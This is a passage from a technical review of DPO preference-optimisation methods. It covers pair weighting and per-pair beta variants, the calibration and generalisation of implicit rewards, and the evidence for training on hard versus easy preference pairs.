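where k is a small constant, and training also picks the lambda_i that minimises the loss, within fixed limits. For a given lambda_i, the weight is beta sigma(−beta h/lambda_i) and the best margin is lambda_i logit(q)/beta. Undecided pairs get a small lambda_i, which keeps their rewards close together. Pairs with large margins get a large one, which allows their rewards to move further apart. Beta-DPO does the opposite, since it shortens the target for pairs with large margins.

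Between its limits, lambda_i is proportional to the size of the margin, regardless of sign, so beta h/lambda_i takes only two values, one positive and one negative. With k at 0.1, correctly ranked pairs have a weight of 0.28 beta and misranked pairs 0.72 beta, regardless of margin size. The margins of strongly preferred pairs therefore keep growing, and a label that the model confidently contradicts keeps most of its influence. Imai and colleagues point out that this method and beta-DPO both assign a single value for sensitivity, whereas MixDPO averages over a distribution.

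### Many rejected responses for one prompt

Recommendation systems often have one item that a user chose and many that the user ignored. One extension of DPO averages the log-ratios of all the rejected items and compares the chosen item with that average, so the rejected items share a single factor, 1 − p. Suppose there are ten rejected items, and nine have a margin of 40 nats while the model misranks the tenth by 5 nats. The average margin is 35.5 nats, so at a beta of 0.1 the factor is 0.028. If each rejected item formed a separate pair and the loss averaged over the ten pairs, the misranked item would have about 22 times as much weight as it does with the shared factor.

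Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, observed that as the number of rejected items grew, recommendations first improved and then deteriorated, even though the loss kept falling. The share of rejected items that were at least as likely as the chosen one under the model rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. The researchers attribute this to easy items dominating the gradient.

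DynamicPO trains only on the difficult rejected items. If the policy gives any rejected items a higher log-probability than the chosen one, it uses those. Otherwise, it sorts the rejected items into three clusters by log-probability and uses the most probable cluster. This selection depends on raw probabilities, so it can differ from selecting misranked pairs.

DynamicPO then gives each selected item its own beta:

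beta = beta_0 [1 + alpha tanh((d_p − d_n − gamma)/(|d_p| + |d_n|))]

Here d_p is the chosen item's lead over the difficult item in log-probability, d_n is the difficult item's lead over the average easy one, and gamma is the lead the chosen item should have. Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so beta stays positive for any alpha below 1. When Hu and colleagues kept their selection but replaced their rule for beta with beta-DPO's, performance fell by 0.32%.

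Hu and colleagues lower beta for the hardest items to let the policy move further from the reference model, and they say this also concentrates gradients on those items. However, if each item's beta multiplies its own log-ratio, a lower beta also reduces that item's share of the gradient. The extra weight on difficult items comes from the selection step. Hu and colleagues report better accuracy on music, book and game datasets, but language-model training normally uses one rejected response per prompt, so the averaging problem does not arise there.

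### Balancing the two responses within a pair

While the methods so far change how much one comparison matters relative to another, *AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) mainly changes the balance between the chosen and rejected responses. It starts from the claim that DPO suppresses rejected responses faster than it promotes chosen ones. For example, if the policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability is five times as large in magnitude as the derivative with respect to the chosen response's probability.

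Liu, Bai and colleagues' argument about length rests on the same calculation, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance disappears in log-probabilities. AdaDPO therefore introduces a deliberate imbalance in log-probabilities. It leaves beta unchanged for the rejected response and uses a different coefficient for the chosen one:

beta_w = beta × exp(chosen log-ratio per token − rejected log-ratio per token)

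The code applies a stop-gradient to the exponential and caps it at 2. Without the division by length, the exponential would exceed this cap for any pair with a margin above 0.69 nats.

Suppose both responses have 20 tokens, with log-ratios of +2 and −3 as in the report's first worked example. The exponential is 1.28, so beta_w is 0.128. The chosen response has a weight of 0.047 and the rejected one 0.036, whereas DPO gives both 0.038. If both responses have lost probability, with log-ratios of −3 and −8, the chosen response's weight rises to 0.051. AdaDPO therefore pushes somewhat harder against this loss of probability, which doesn't affect DPO's weights. The total weight of the pair also changes slightly.

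For a misranked pair, the exponential is below 1, so AdaDPO promotes the chosen response less than it suppresses the rejected one. It gives the extra promotion to pairs the model already ranks correctly.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO and AdaDPO, using 16 combinations of learning rate and beta for each. AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score in 13 of the 16 and the higher raw win rate in 9. Its best length-controlled score was 48.3, against 46.4 for DPO, with a standard error of 1.8. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical prompts, DPO scored 42.9 and AdaDPO 41.5, a difference within the margin of error.

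The results seem more sensitive to the cap than Chen and colleagues suggest. They call results robust for caps between 1.5 and 2.5, but at a beta of 0.01 the score fell from 44.2 to 40.5 when the cap rose from 2 to 2.5. That drop is larger than AdaDPO's advantage over DPO in the main comparison.

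## Whether the implicit reward is calibrated

Using the weight beta(1 − p), or most of its modified versions, makes sense only if p is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often people prefer the response. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 to the response it favours in each of a group of pairs, but people prefer that response only 75% of the time. A label that agrees with the model then has a weight of 0.05 beta instead of 0.25 beta, so pairs with such labels contribute little to training even though the model could still learn from them. A label that contradicts the model has a weight of 0.95 beta instead of 0.75 beta. One contradicting label therefore counts as much as 19 agreeing ones, compared with 3 if the predictions were calibrated.

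Overconfidence also misleads methods that infer label errors from p, because correct labels that contradict the model look more like mistakes.

### How to test calibration

The test needs pairs that the model has not trained on. A model that has memorised its training labels predicts almost all of them correctly, which doesn't show whether a new labeller would agree.

The order of the two responses also matters. Preference datasets list the chosen response first, so among pairs with p = 0.8, the first response has won 100% of the time. We therefore shuffle each pair and compute the probability that the response now listed first is the preferred one. Labellers should have preferred 80% of the responses given a probability of 0.8. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of reward models, counts each pair in both orders with opposite labels, which has the same effect. *Subspace Inference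 Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), a study of control tasks, always lists the preferred item second, so its calibration plots cover only half of the probability range.

The mistake is easy to make in code. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a function that computes the probability that the chosen response wins, followed by one that sorts predictions into ten bins and compares each bin's average prediction with the observed frequency. A reader who passes the first function's output straight to the second, with a label of 1 for every pair, will find a frequency of 100% in every bin. The second function also leaves out predictions that round to exactly 1. In single precision this happens above a reward margin of about 17, so the test misses the most confident predictions.

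A reliability curve plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average prediction. Calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal. An overconfident model has a curve flatter than the diagonal, because its favoured responses win less often than predicted and the others win more often. An underconfident model has an S-shaped curve. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the curve as the average gap between prediction and frequency, weighted by the share of predictions in each bin. Here is an example for the response that the model favours in each pair.

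| Share of pairs | Average prediction | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 40% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11. Small bins make this figure unreliable. If a bin holds 100 pairs and the true frequency is 0.8, the observed frequency has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the favoured response wins, is 66% in this example. It does not measure calibration, because multiplying every reward margin by the same positive number leaves the rankings unchanged. Multiplying by ten, for example, would change a prediction of 0.75 to 0.99998. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, leaves beta out of the implicit reward. This does not affect the rankings, but it means the scores cannot be used as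 probabilities.

Training can also improve the ranking without improving the size of the margins to match. In the UltraFeedback experiments of *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, one version of the method beat the nearest baseline's test accuracy by about 8 percentage points. But its margins had a substantially weaker linear correlation with the dataset's score differences than those of a less accurate version.

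ECE has the opposite weakness, because a model can have a low ECE without ranking any responses. At the start of DPO, every prediction is 0.5. With each pair counted in both orders, exactly half the responses win, so the untrained model has an ECE of zero. The average DPO loss on held-out pairs penalises both bad rankings and bad probabilities. For the group in the bottom row of the table, the trained model ranks three-quarters of the pairs correctly, but its loss is 0.79, worse than the untrained model's 0.69.

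### Correcting overconfident predictions

A prediction of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94, and a frequency of 0.75 has log-odds of 1.10. To correct the prediction, we multiply its log-odds by 1.10/2.94 = 0.37, which raises the factor 1 − p from 0.05 to 0.25.

Practitioners usually fit one factor to all held-out pairs by minimising the average loss, a technique called temperature scaling. In the example, the best factor is about 0.40. It changes the three predictions to 0.52, 0.61 and 0.76 and reduces the ECE from 0.11 to 0.03, while accuracy stays at 66%. The middle group is now slightly underconfident, because its log-odds were too large by a smaller factor than those of the most confident group.

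Rescaling after training changes the prediction p but not the probability the policy assigns to any response. For example, if beta is 0.1 and a pair has a margin h of 29.4 nats, p is 0.95. Using 0.037 in place of beta when computing p lowers it to 0.75. Rescaling is enough if the developer wants to use the implicit reward to filter data or to estimate the chance that a label is wrong.

Training with a beta of 0.037 has a different effect, because the policy adapts to that beta. A prediction of 0.95 then requires a margin of 79 nats. If the new run fits its labels as closely as the old one did, its predictions will be just as overconfident, and the policy will be further from the reference model.

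If a developer puts the corrected probability into the training weight, the weight becomes beta × sigma(−0.37 beta h). This is a constant times the DPO weight for a beta of 0.037, and Adam largely cancels the constant. Pairs the model has already learned regain some influence, but their margins also grow further, because their small weight had slowed that growth. Soft labels or earlier stopping can limit overconfidence without this side effect.

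The policy itself may also need correcting. At a beta of 0.1, DPO's best margin for a true preference probability of 0.75 is 11.0 nats, so a margin of 29.4 nats is 2.7 times as large as it should be. Mixing the policy with the reference model, as Liu, Guo and colleagues do, would bring the margin back to 11.0 nats at a lambda of 0.37.

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) estimate how reliable each label is from how strongly the model contradicts it. They point out that a fixed threshold on raw margins flags more and more labels as the policy sharpens and margins grow. Suppose reward margins are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a method flags any label with a margin below −2.2 as unreliable. It flags fewer than 0.1% of labels at first, but about 4% after every margin has tripled, although the model's rankings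 are the same.

Luo and colleagues therefore divide each margin by a robust estimate of the margins' standard deviation before judging the labels. They don't subtract the mean, so a negative margin still signals disagreement. The scaling keeps the share of suspect labels stable when all margins grow together, but it doesn't make the probabilities calibrated, because the standard deviation comes from the model's own margins. Measuring how often predictions of a given size are right requires comparing them with new labels.

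Some label errors remain undetectable even with perfect calibration. Luo and colleagues consider a single label that is equally likely to be faithful or reversed, when the true reward margin d is known. No method can tell which it is with an error rate below 1/(1 + exp(|d|)). If the true preference probability is 0.75, this minimum is 25%, but an overconfident prediction of 0.95 would give an incorrect estimate of 5%.

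### How the implicit reward performs on new responses

A rescaling factor fitted on one dataset helps on another only if the reward behaves similarly there. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared DPO's implicit reward with the separate, "explicit" reward models used in RLHF. They trained both kinds from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, each on one of three preference datasets, and tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five others. They ran DPO for two epochs with a beta of 0.03 and used three random seeds for each combination.

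On familiar data, the implicit reward and the explicit reward model were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate more than 90% of the time. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's accuracy fell by an average of 3% across five such settings, and by 7% at most. The implicit reward also did worse when they changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the model that wrote the responses.

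This matters for online DPO, where the responses come from a policy that keeps changing. If accuracy falls on the new responses while the margins stay the same size, predictions that were calibrated at first become overconfident. Lin and colleagues tested how labeling new pairs with the explicit reward model or the implicit reward affects performance, though they did not measure this overconfidence. Gemma-2B scored 10.1 on AlpacaEval after ordinary DPO. After two further rounds, it reached 13.9 with labels from the explicit model and 11.1 with labels from the implicit reward.

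*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence against one popular explanation for why implicit rewards do poorly, which is that they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The test was a puzzle that asks for a route through a graph, visiting every point once and returning to the start. The implicit reward told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, even though its model never generated a correct route.

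Razin and colleagues' own explanation is that the implicit reward depends more on the exact words than an explicit reward model's score does. The explicit score depends on an internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and raising the probability of the chosen tokens can lower the reward of a paraphrase that uses different ones. In a simplified case, with one-token responses and fixed internal representations, they prove that training never changes the reward difference between two tokens absent from the data. The implicit reward's accuracy on such pairs therefore stays at 50%.

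Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed, using four hand-written responses of each kind. Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards were still perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time.

A broader experiment used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy.

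| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics responses | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

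After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward was clearly better on mathematics and code, so it isn't always worse. On familiar data, Lin and colleagues found no gap, but Razin and colleagues found one of more than 10 percentage points on UltraFeedback. The two studies used different models and training settings, so the size of the gap probably depends on both.

If a model is calibrated, the average probability it gives to its favoured response equals its accuracy. An implicit reward with an accuracy of 0.646 should therefore give its favoured responses an average probability of 0.646. If all its predictions were equally confident, the margin at a beta of 0.1 would be only 6 nats. A model with much larger margins on such pairs must be overconfident.

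The dependence on wording also affects the weights. A correctly labelled pair in unfamiliar wording can look badly misranked, so a method that treats strong disagreement with the label as a sign of label error may wrongly discount it. Conversely, a new pair that shares many tokens with earlier ones may start with a high p before the model has learned what makes the preferred response better.

### Cal-DPO and external reward scales

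Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, use the word "calibration" in another sense. DPO fixes only the difference between two implicit rewards, so both can fall together. Xiao and colleagues call an implicit reward scale-calibrated if each response's log-ratio equals its true reward divided by beta. When they have only preference labels, they set the true reward to ½ for the chosen response and −½ for the rejected one, which gives

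loss = −log sigma(h) + (a_w − 1/(2 beta))² + (a_l + 1/(2 beta))²

where a_w and a_l are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The first term is the DPO loss without beta. At a beta of 0.1, the other two terms pull the log-ratios towards +5 and −5 nats, so the margin ends up near 10 nats.

Cal-DPO's squared term directly discourages the chosen response from losing probability. When Xiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward of the chosen responses fell below zero with DPO but kept rising with Cal-DPO. The squared term also changes how training examples are weighted. At the start of training with a beta of 0.1, the preference term contributes 0.5 to the upward gradient on the chosen log-ratio, while the squared term contributes 10. The gradient therefore depends mainly on how far each response is from its target, and little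 on p.

Cal-DPO doesn't calibrate the predicted probabilities, because its target is the same for every labelled pair, however strong the preference. A margin of 10 nats gives a probability of 0.99995 under the formula in Cal-DPO's loss, sigma(h), and 0.73 under DPO's, sigma(beta h). If many labellers judge the same pair and 75% prefer one response, the margin that minimizes Cal-DPO's loss is about 4.8 nats. The two formulas then give 0.99 and 0.62, and neither matches the labellers' 75%. The proof that Cal-DPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF assumes that the squared terms contain the true rewards, but Cal-DPO uses ½ and −½, which generally aren't the true rewards.

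The method did improve the model's answers. The table shows benchmark scores for grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and following precise instructions (IFEval).

| Benchmark | Before training | DPO | Best other baseline | Cal-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28.1 | 21.8 | 33.7 | 34.9 |
| MATH | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| IFEval | 3.2 | 10.5 | 13.3 | 21.7 |

Cal-DPO's large gain over DPO on GSM8K is partly because DPO made the model worse. SLiC, which has no target for individual responses, came within about 1 point of Cal-DPO. The advantage on IFEval is better evidence for Cal-DPO.

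Other methods use a scale that contains more information than the labels. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) combines DPO's reward with one based on ratings, giving more weight to the one with the smaller estimated error. It proves that the combined error is at most twice the smaller of the two. For image generators, *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) replaces raw rewards with an estimated win rate against the reference model's outputs. It argues that a Bradley–Terry reward can predict preferences accurately and still be a poor measure of quality. But the win rates come from a reward model, so errors in its probabilities carry over to them.

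### Direct measurements of calibration

Few studies have measured the calibration of DPO's preference probabilities. *RewardUQ* does so in a comparison of four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. One method averages DPO's implicit reward over several runs of the model, each with a different random part of its final representation switched off. The models were trained on about 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs and tested on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. For Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, *RewardUQ* reports an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1 for the methods compared. The smaller model's predictions clustered around 0.5, and its more confident ones were slightly overconfident. The paper suggests that greater overconfidence in larger models may explain why their scores on its combined measure of accuracy and confidence improved so little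 with size.

This is encouraging, but the study favoured calibrated models by excluding settings with an ECE above 0.05 on validation data before picking the best ones. The result therefore shows that developers can find settings at which the implicit reward is reasonably calibrated. A DPO run tuned for win rate may be much worse calibrated, particularly at a small beta. An ECE just below 0.1 is also not a very strict standard, since the overconfident model in the earlier example has an ECE of 0.11.

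Calibration error varies widely among other reward models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 26.7% on RewardBench for a 32-billion-parameter baseline and 5.2% for its best model. The paper groups scores into bad, normal and good before comparing them with verified labels, so its figures can't be compared directly with those in *RewardUQ*. Neither model uses DPO's implicit reward.

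Comparing implicit margins with those of a separate reward model gives indirect evidence about calibration. *Less is More* (2025) computed implicit margins with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on 2,000 pairs, and external margins with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The two barely correlated on any of the four datasets, while implicit margins from different language models correlated strongly with each other. At least one kind of margin must therefore be a poor guide to preference strength on these datasets, but the comparison cannot show which. Agreement between implicit rewards is weak evidence that they are right, because they may share a bias, such as the sensitivity to wording that Razin and colleagues describe.

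Studies of a model's confidence in its own answers don't measure whether its preference probabilities are calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on question-answering tasks and found that supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO made calibration worse. DPO can have this effect even if the preference probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Suppose the reference model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.75, and labellers also prefer that answer 75% of the time. At the study's beta of 0.05, DPO's optimal policy adds 22 nats to the answer's log-odds. The model then gives that answer almost every time, although its predicted preference probability is still 0.75.

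## Whether to stress hard or easy pairs

DPO gives its largest weights to misranked pairs. Several studies nevertheless report better models when training gives hard pairs less weight or drops them, while others report gains from training on hard pairs alone. The studies disagree partly because researchers use "hard" for at least five different properties of a pair.

### Five meanings of "hard"

A pair can be hard in several ways. The policy may misrank it, giving it a negative reward margin. The chosen response may be less probable than the rejected one, regardless of how training has changed either probability. The two responses may be almost equally good, or the label may be wrong. The preference may also depend on something beyond the model's capacity, such as whether a long sum is correct. DPO's weight depends only on the reward margin, so the other properties affect the weight only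 through that margin.

| Why the pair is hard | Usual evidence | Weight under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Misranked | Negative reward margin | Above beta/2 |
| Chosen response less probable | Raw log-probabilities | beta/2 at first, then falling as the margin grows |
| Near-tie in quality | Small gap between a judge's scores | Near beta/2 while similar pairs carry conflicting labels |
| Wrong label | New labels from other judges | Above beta/2 if the model has learned the true preference |
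| Beyond the model's capacity | High loss on held-out pairs | Near or above beta/2 unless the model memorises the label |

A pair can be hard in one sense and easy in another. If the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and each extra token lowers its log-probability by about 1 nat, its log-probability starts about 100 nats below that of the rejected response. The label may still be correct, the difference in quality obvious, and the reward margin positive after a few updates.

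### Rankings that DPO seldom reverses

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* is about the second meaning. It tracks, during DPO training, which response the policy makes more probable in pairs from Anthropic's dialogues. In a run with Pythia-2.8B, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the rankings it initially got wrong by the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The released models Zephyr-7B and Tulu 2, also trained with DPO, gave the chosen response the higher probability in only 42% of pairs from one validation set, or 53–54% after a correction for length.

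The DPO loss depends on h, the change from the reference model in the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses. If the reference model favours the rejected response by c nats, the policy ranks the chosen response higher only when h exceeds c, and by then the loss has fallen to −log sigma(beta c).

| Initial lead of the rejected response | Beta | Loss at reversal | 1 − p at reversal |
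|---|---|---|---|
| 20 nats | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 20 nats | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 100 nats | 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 100 nats | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

With a 20-nat deficit and a beta of 0.1, the factor 1 − p falls from 0.5 to 0.12 by the time the ranking reverses. With a 100-nat deficit, the pair has almost no weight by then. A smaller beta makes reversal much easier, which fits the sweep by Liu, Liu and Cohan. But their Mistral model gave worse answers at the smallest beta than at 0.1, so reversing more rankings did not make the model better.

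The optimal policy may not reverse the reference model's ranking of a pair. At a beta of 0.1, the optimum for a response preferred 75% of the time is a gain of 11 nats in log-probability relative to the other response. If the preferred response started 20 nats behind, it would still be 9 nats behind.

Later work confuses two meanings of "hard" when it cites this finding as evidence that DPO focuses on misranked pairs and fails to correct them. A pair is misranked when the model gives the chosen response a lower probability than the rejected one, but DPO weights pairs by their reward margin, which measures change from the reference model. Every margin is zero when training begins, so misranked pairs get no extra weight at that point. The paper also reports that the loss fell and the reward margin grew on most pairs whose ranking stayed wrong, so DPO was learning from those pairs, though not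 enough to reverse the reference model's ranking.

### The case for hard pairs

The best argument for DPO's own weighting is that it fits the labels correctly. When labellers disagree, giving less weight to labels that contradict the model's predictions would make it overconfident. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy can express the true preferences, maximum likelihood also makes the most efficient use of a large dataset. The model can learn little more from pairs it already predicts well.

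Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, go further and train on hard pairs alone. They compute each pair's reward margin from an aligned Llama 3 model and the fine-tuned model it started from. They then train a different model on the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained with DPO on four datasets.

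| Dataset | Lowest-margin 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 |

The selected pairs beat a random tenth by about 1 point in each of the four comparisons. The AdaDPO study reported a standard error of 1.8 points for this benchmark, so any single difference is weak evidence, but all four favor the selected pairs, as do the differences in raw win rate.

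Qi and colleagues also trained reward models based on Gemma-2-2B. With all four datasets, training on the lowest-margin pairs gave higher overall accuracy on RewardBench than training on random pairs, but it beat training on the full dataset in only one case. Accuracy suffered most on reasoning questions. With Skywork data, it was 61% after training on the lowest-margin pairs, 63% after training on random pairs and 84% after training on the full dataset.

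Their theory doesn't match their selection rule. They argue that the gradient weight peaks at a margin of zero, where the model is most uncertain. This is true only if we exclude negative margins, because 1 − p keeps rising as the margin falls below zero. They acknowledge that negative margins indicate reversed preferences and exclude them from the theory, yet the selection rule puts the most negative margins first. If the Llama 3 model misranks at least 10% of a dataset, every selected pair is one it misranks. The experiments therefore support training on pairs that contradict another model's ranking, which is more surprising than what the theory predicts.

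Length explains part of the gain from choosing the lowest-margin pairs. Overall reward-model accuracy was 71.9% with random Skywork pairs, 73.0% with the longest 10%, and 75.9% with the lowest-margin pairs, so choosing by length produced a little over a quarter of the gain.

*DA-DPO* (2026), a method for models that process images as well as text, also tries to reduce overfitting on easy pairs. It gives each pair its own beta according to the pair's difficulty, which changes the pair's best margin as well as its weight.

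### The case for easier pairs

The opposing argument is that hard pairs can dominate training without teaching the model anything useful. If a model has reached p = 0.8 on the easy half of a dataset and p = 0.4 on the hard half, the hard half supplies 75% of the weight. When those hard pairs contain label errors or preferences the model cannot grasp, most of the weight goes to pairs that it can only memorise.

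Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the most extensive evidence in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They first tested whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair. For 300 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, they recorded the training step after which the reward margin stayed above 0.4, which is 40 nats at their beta of 0.01. The pairs reached this point in much the same order across 40 runs with four models and different samples of training data.

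Measuring the learning step takes a lot of compute, so they used a measure of difficulty that takes less. They split the dataset in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and computed the loss of each pair under the model that had not seen it. They did this for three random splits and averaged each pair's three losses. This held-out loss had a correlation of about 0.93 with the average learning step.

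Gao and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on two datasets, using three random seeds. From UltraFeedback they kept the easiest 50% of pairs, meaning those with the lowest held-out loss, and from the smaller Argilla dataset the easiest 60%. All four models did better on the easy pairs than on the full data, even though the researchers had tuned the learning rate for the full data. Sorting the easy pairs by difficulty worked about as well as shuffling them, so the gain came from leaving out the hard ones.

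The final method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. The table compares it with ordinary DPO, including on the GSM8K mathematics test.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 30.4 |
| Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 | 54.8 |
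| Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 | 48.8 |

Gao and colleagues took the win rates for ordinary DPO from the SimPO paper, so some of the difference may come from training details. The runs with a shared learning rate also show the effect and are better evidence of it. The gains in raw win rate are larger than the length-controlled ones, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer answers.

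The drop in mathematics is a real drawback. Gao and colleagues attribute it partly to answers in the wrong format and partly to the selection, which removes many mathematical pairs. When they kept 60% of the data instead of 50%, Mistral's GSM8K score recovered to 28.6.

A gentler approach keeps every pair and reduces the weight of the misranked ones. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, multiply each pair's loss by p^g, where g is a small constant (they write it as gamma). Differentiating −p^g log p with respect to h gives the weight, in units of beta:

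p^g (1 − p)(1 + g log p)

They set g to 0.05. They also tried the opposite emphasis by multiplying the loss by 1 − p, which gives each pair a weight of (1 − p)(1 − p − p log p). The table shows each weight as a multiple of the weight an undecided pair gets under the same loss.

| p | DPO | FocalPO, g = 0.05 | Opposite emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 2.42 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 1.52 | 2.40 |
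| 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.94 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The FocalPO weight peaks near p = 0.1, a reward margin of about −2.2, rather than near a margin of zero as Liu, Yu and colleagues describe. FocalPO therefore still gives most misranked pairs more weight than pairs with a margin near zero, and only badly misranked pairs lose much weight. The noise likelihood discounts badly misranked pairs far more heavily than FocalPO does.

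They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback prompts.

| Method | Llama: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Llama: raw | Llama: Arena-Hard | Mistral: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.2 | 47.5 | 33.1 | 20.6 |
| SimPO | 53.7 | 47.5 | 33.8 | 21.5 |
| FocalPO | 54.7 | 49.8 | 34.6 | 22.5 |

The opposite emphasis did worse than DPO, which Liu, Yu and colleagues take as support for favouring pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

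FocalPO's 6.5-point gain over DPO on Llama is well beyond the benchmark's standard error, but the change in weights seems too small to explain it. The FocalPO paper used a beta of 0.01 for Mistral, which puts the peak of the FocalPO weight at a margin of −220 nats. At that beta, a pair misranked by 50 nats has p = 0.38, and its weight relative to an undecided pair is only 3% lower than under DPO. The paper reports no repeated runs, so luck and small differences in training may account for part of the gain. FocalPO's lead over SimPO is only 1 point.

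The test of the opposite emphasis is also uneven because it uses an exponent of 1, against 0.05 for FocalPO, and so departs much further from DPO. Its largest proportional effect is on pairs the model has already learned. At p = 0.9, a pair's relative weight falls from 0.20 to 0.05, while at p = 0.1 it rises by only a third. The poor result might therefore come from reducing the weight of learned pairs too early. A fairer test would use an exponent of 0.05 in both directions.

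### Small differences in quality

Near-ties need separate treatment, because a judge can find two responses almost equal even when the model ranks them confidently. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure difficulty by the gap between the scores a language model gave the two responses. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by this gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. Training on pairs with large gaps gave the best AlpacaEval 2 results, and training on pairs with small gaps gave the worst. The samples were the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference.

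Developers already select data this way. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring several responses to each prompt from 1 to 10 and pairing the best with the worst. For helpfulness data, the developers kept a pair only if the scores differed by at least 2 and the better response scored above 6. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

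A small gap makes a label less reliable as well as less informative. Suppose a judge's scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and all true gaps are equally plausible beforehand. The label is then wrong 24% of the time when the recorded gap is 0.5, but only about 0.2% of the time when it is 2. Pang and colleagues' comparison therefore cannot separate the harm of subtle preferences from the harm of wrong labels. To separate them, a developer could ask many judges about each near-tie and keep only the pairs with a small but consistent majority.

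Pang and colleagues argue against discarding near-ties. Their method, MixDPO (unrelated to the random-beta method of Imai and colleagues), first applies DPO to pairs with a score gap of at least 0.5, then uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the remaining 7,387 pairs. They report that this improves on DPO and several variants across three benchmarks judged by language models.

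The second stage ignores the rejected response, so its success shows that the chosen responses are good examples of writing but doesn't show that the comparisons are useful. One control would be to fine-tune on the rejected responses from the same pairs. If the two responses are almost equally good, the results should be similar.

### Wrong labels or too little capacity

Gao and colleagues attribute their results to model capacity, arguing that overly difficult pairs require distinctions the model is too weak to make. Their best evidence comes from Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes trained on the Argilla data, with ten runs per size. Curves fitted to the results peaked when training included the easiest 64% of pairs for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. Larger models could therefore use harder pairs.

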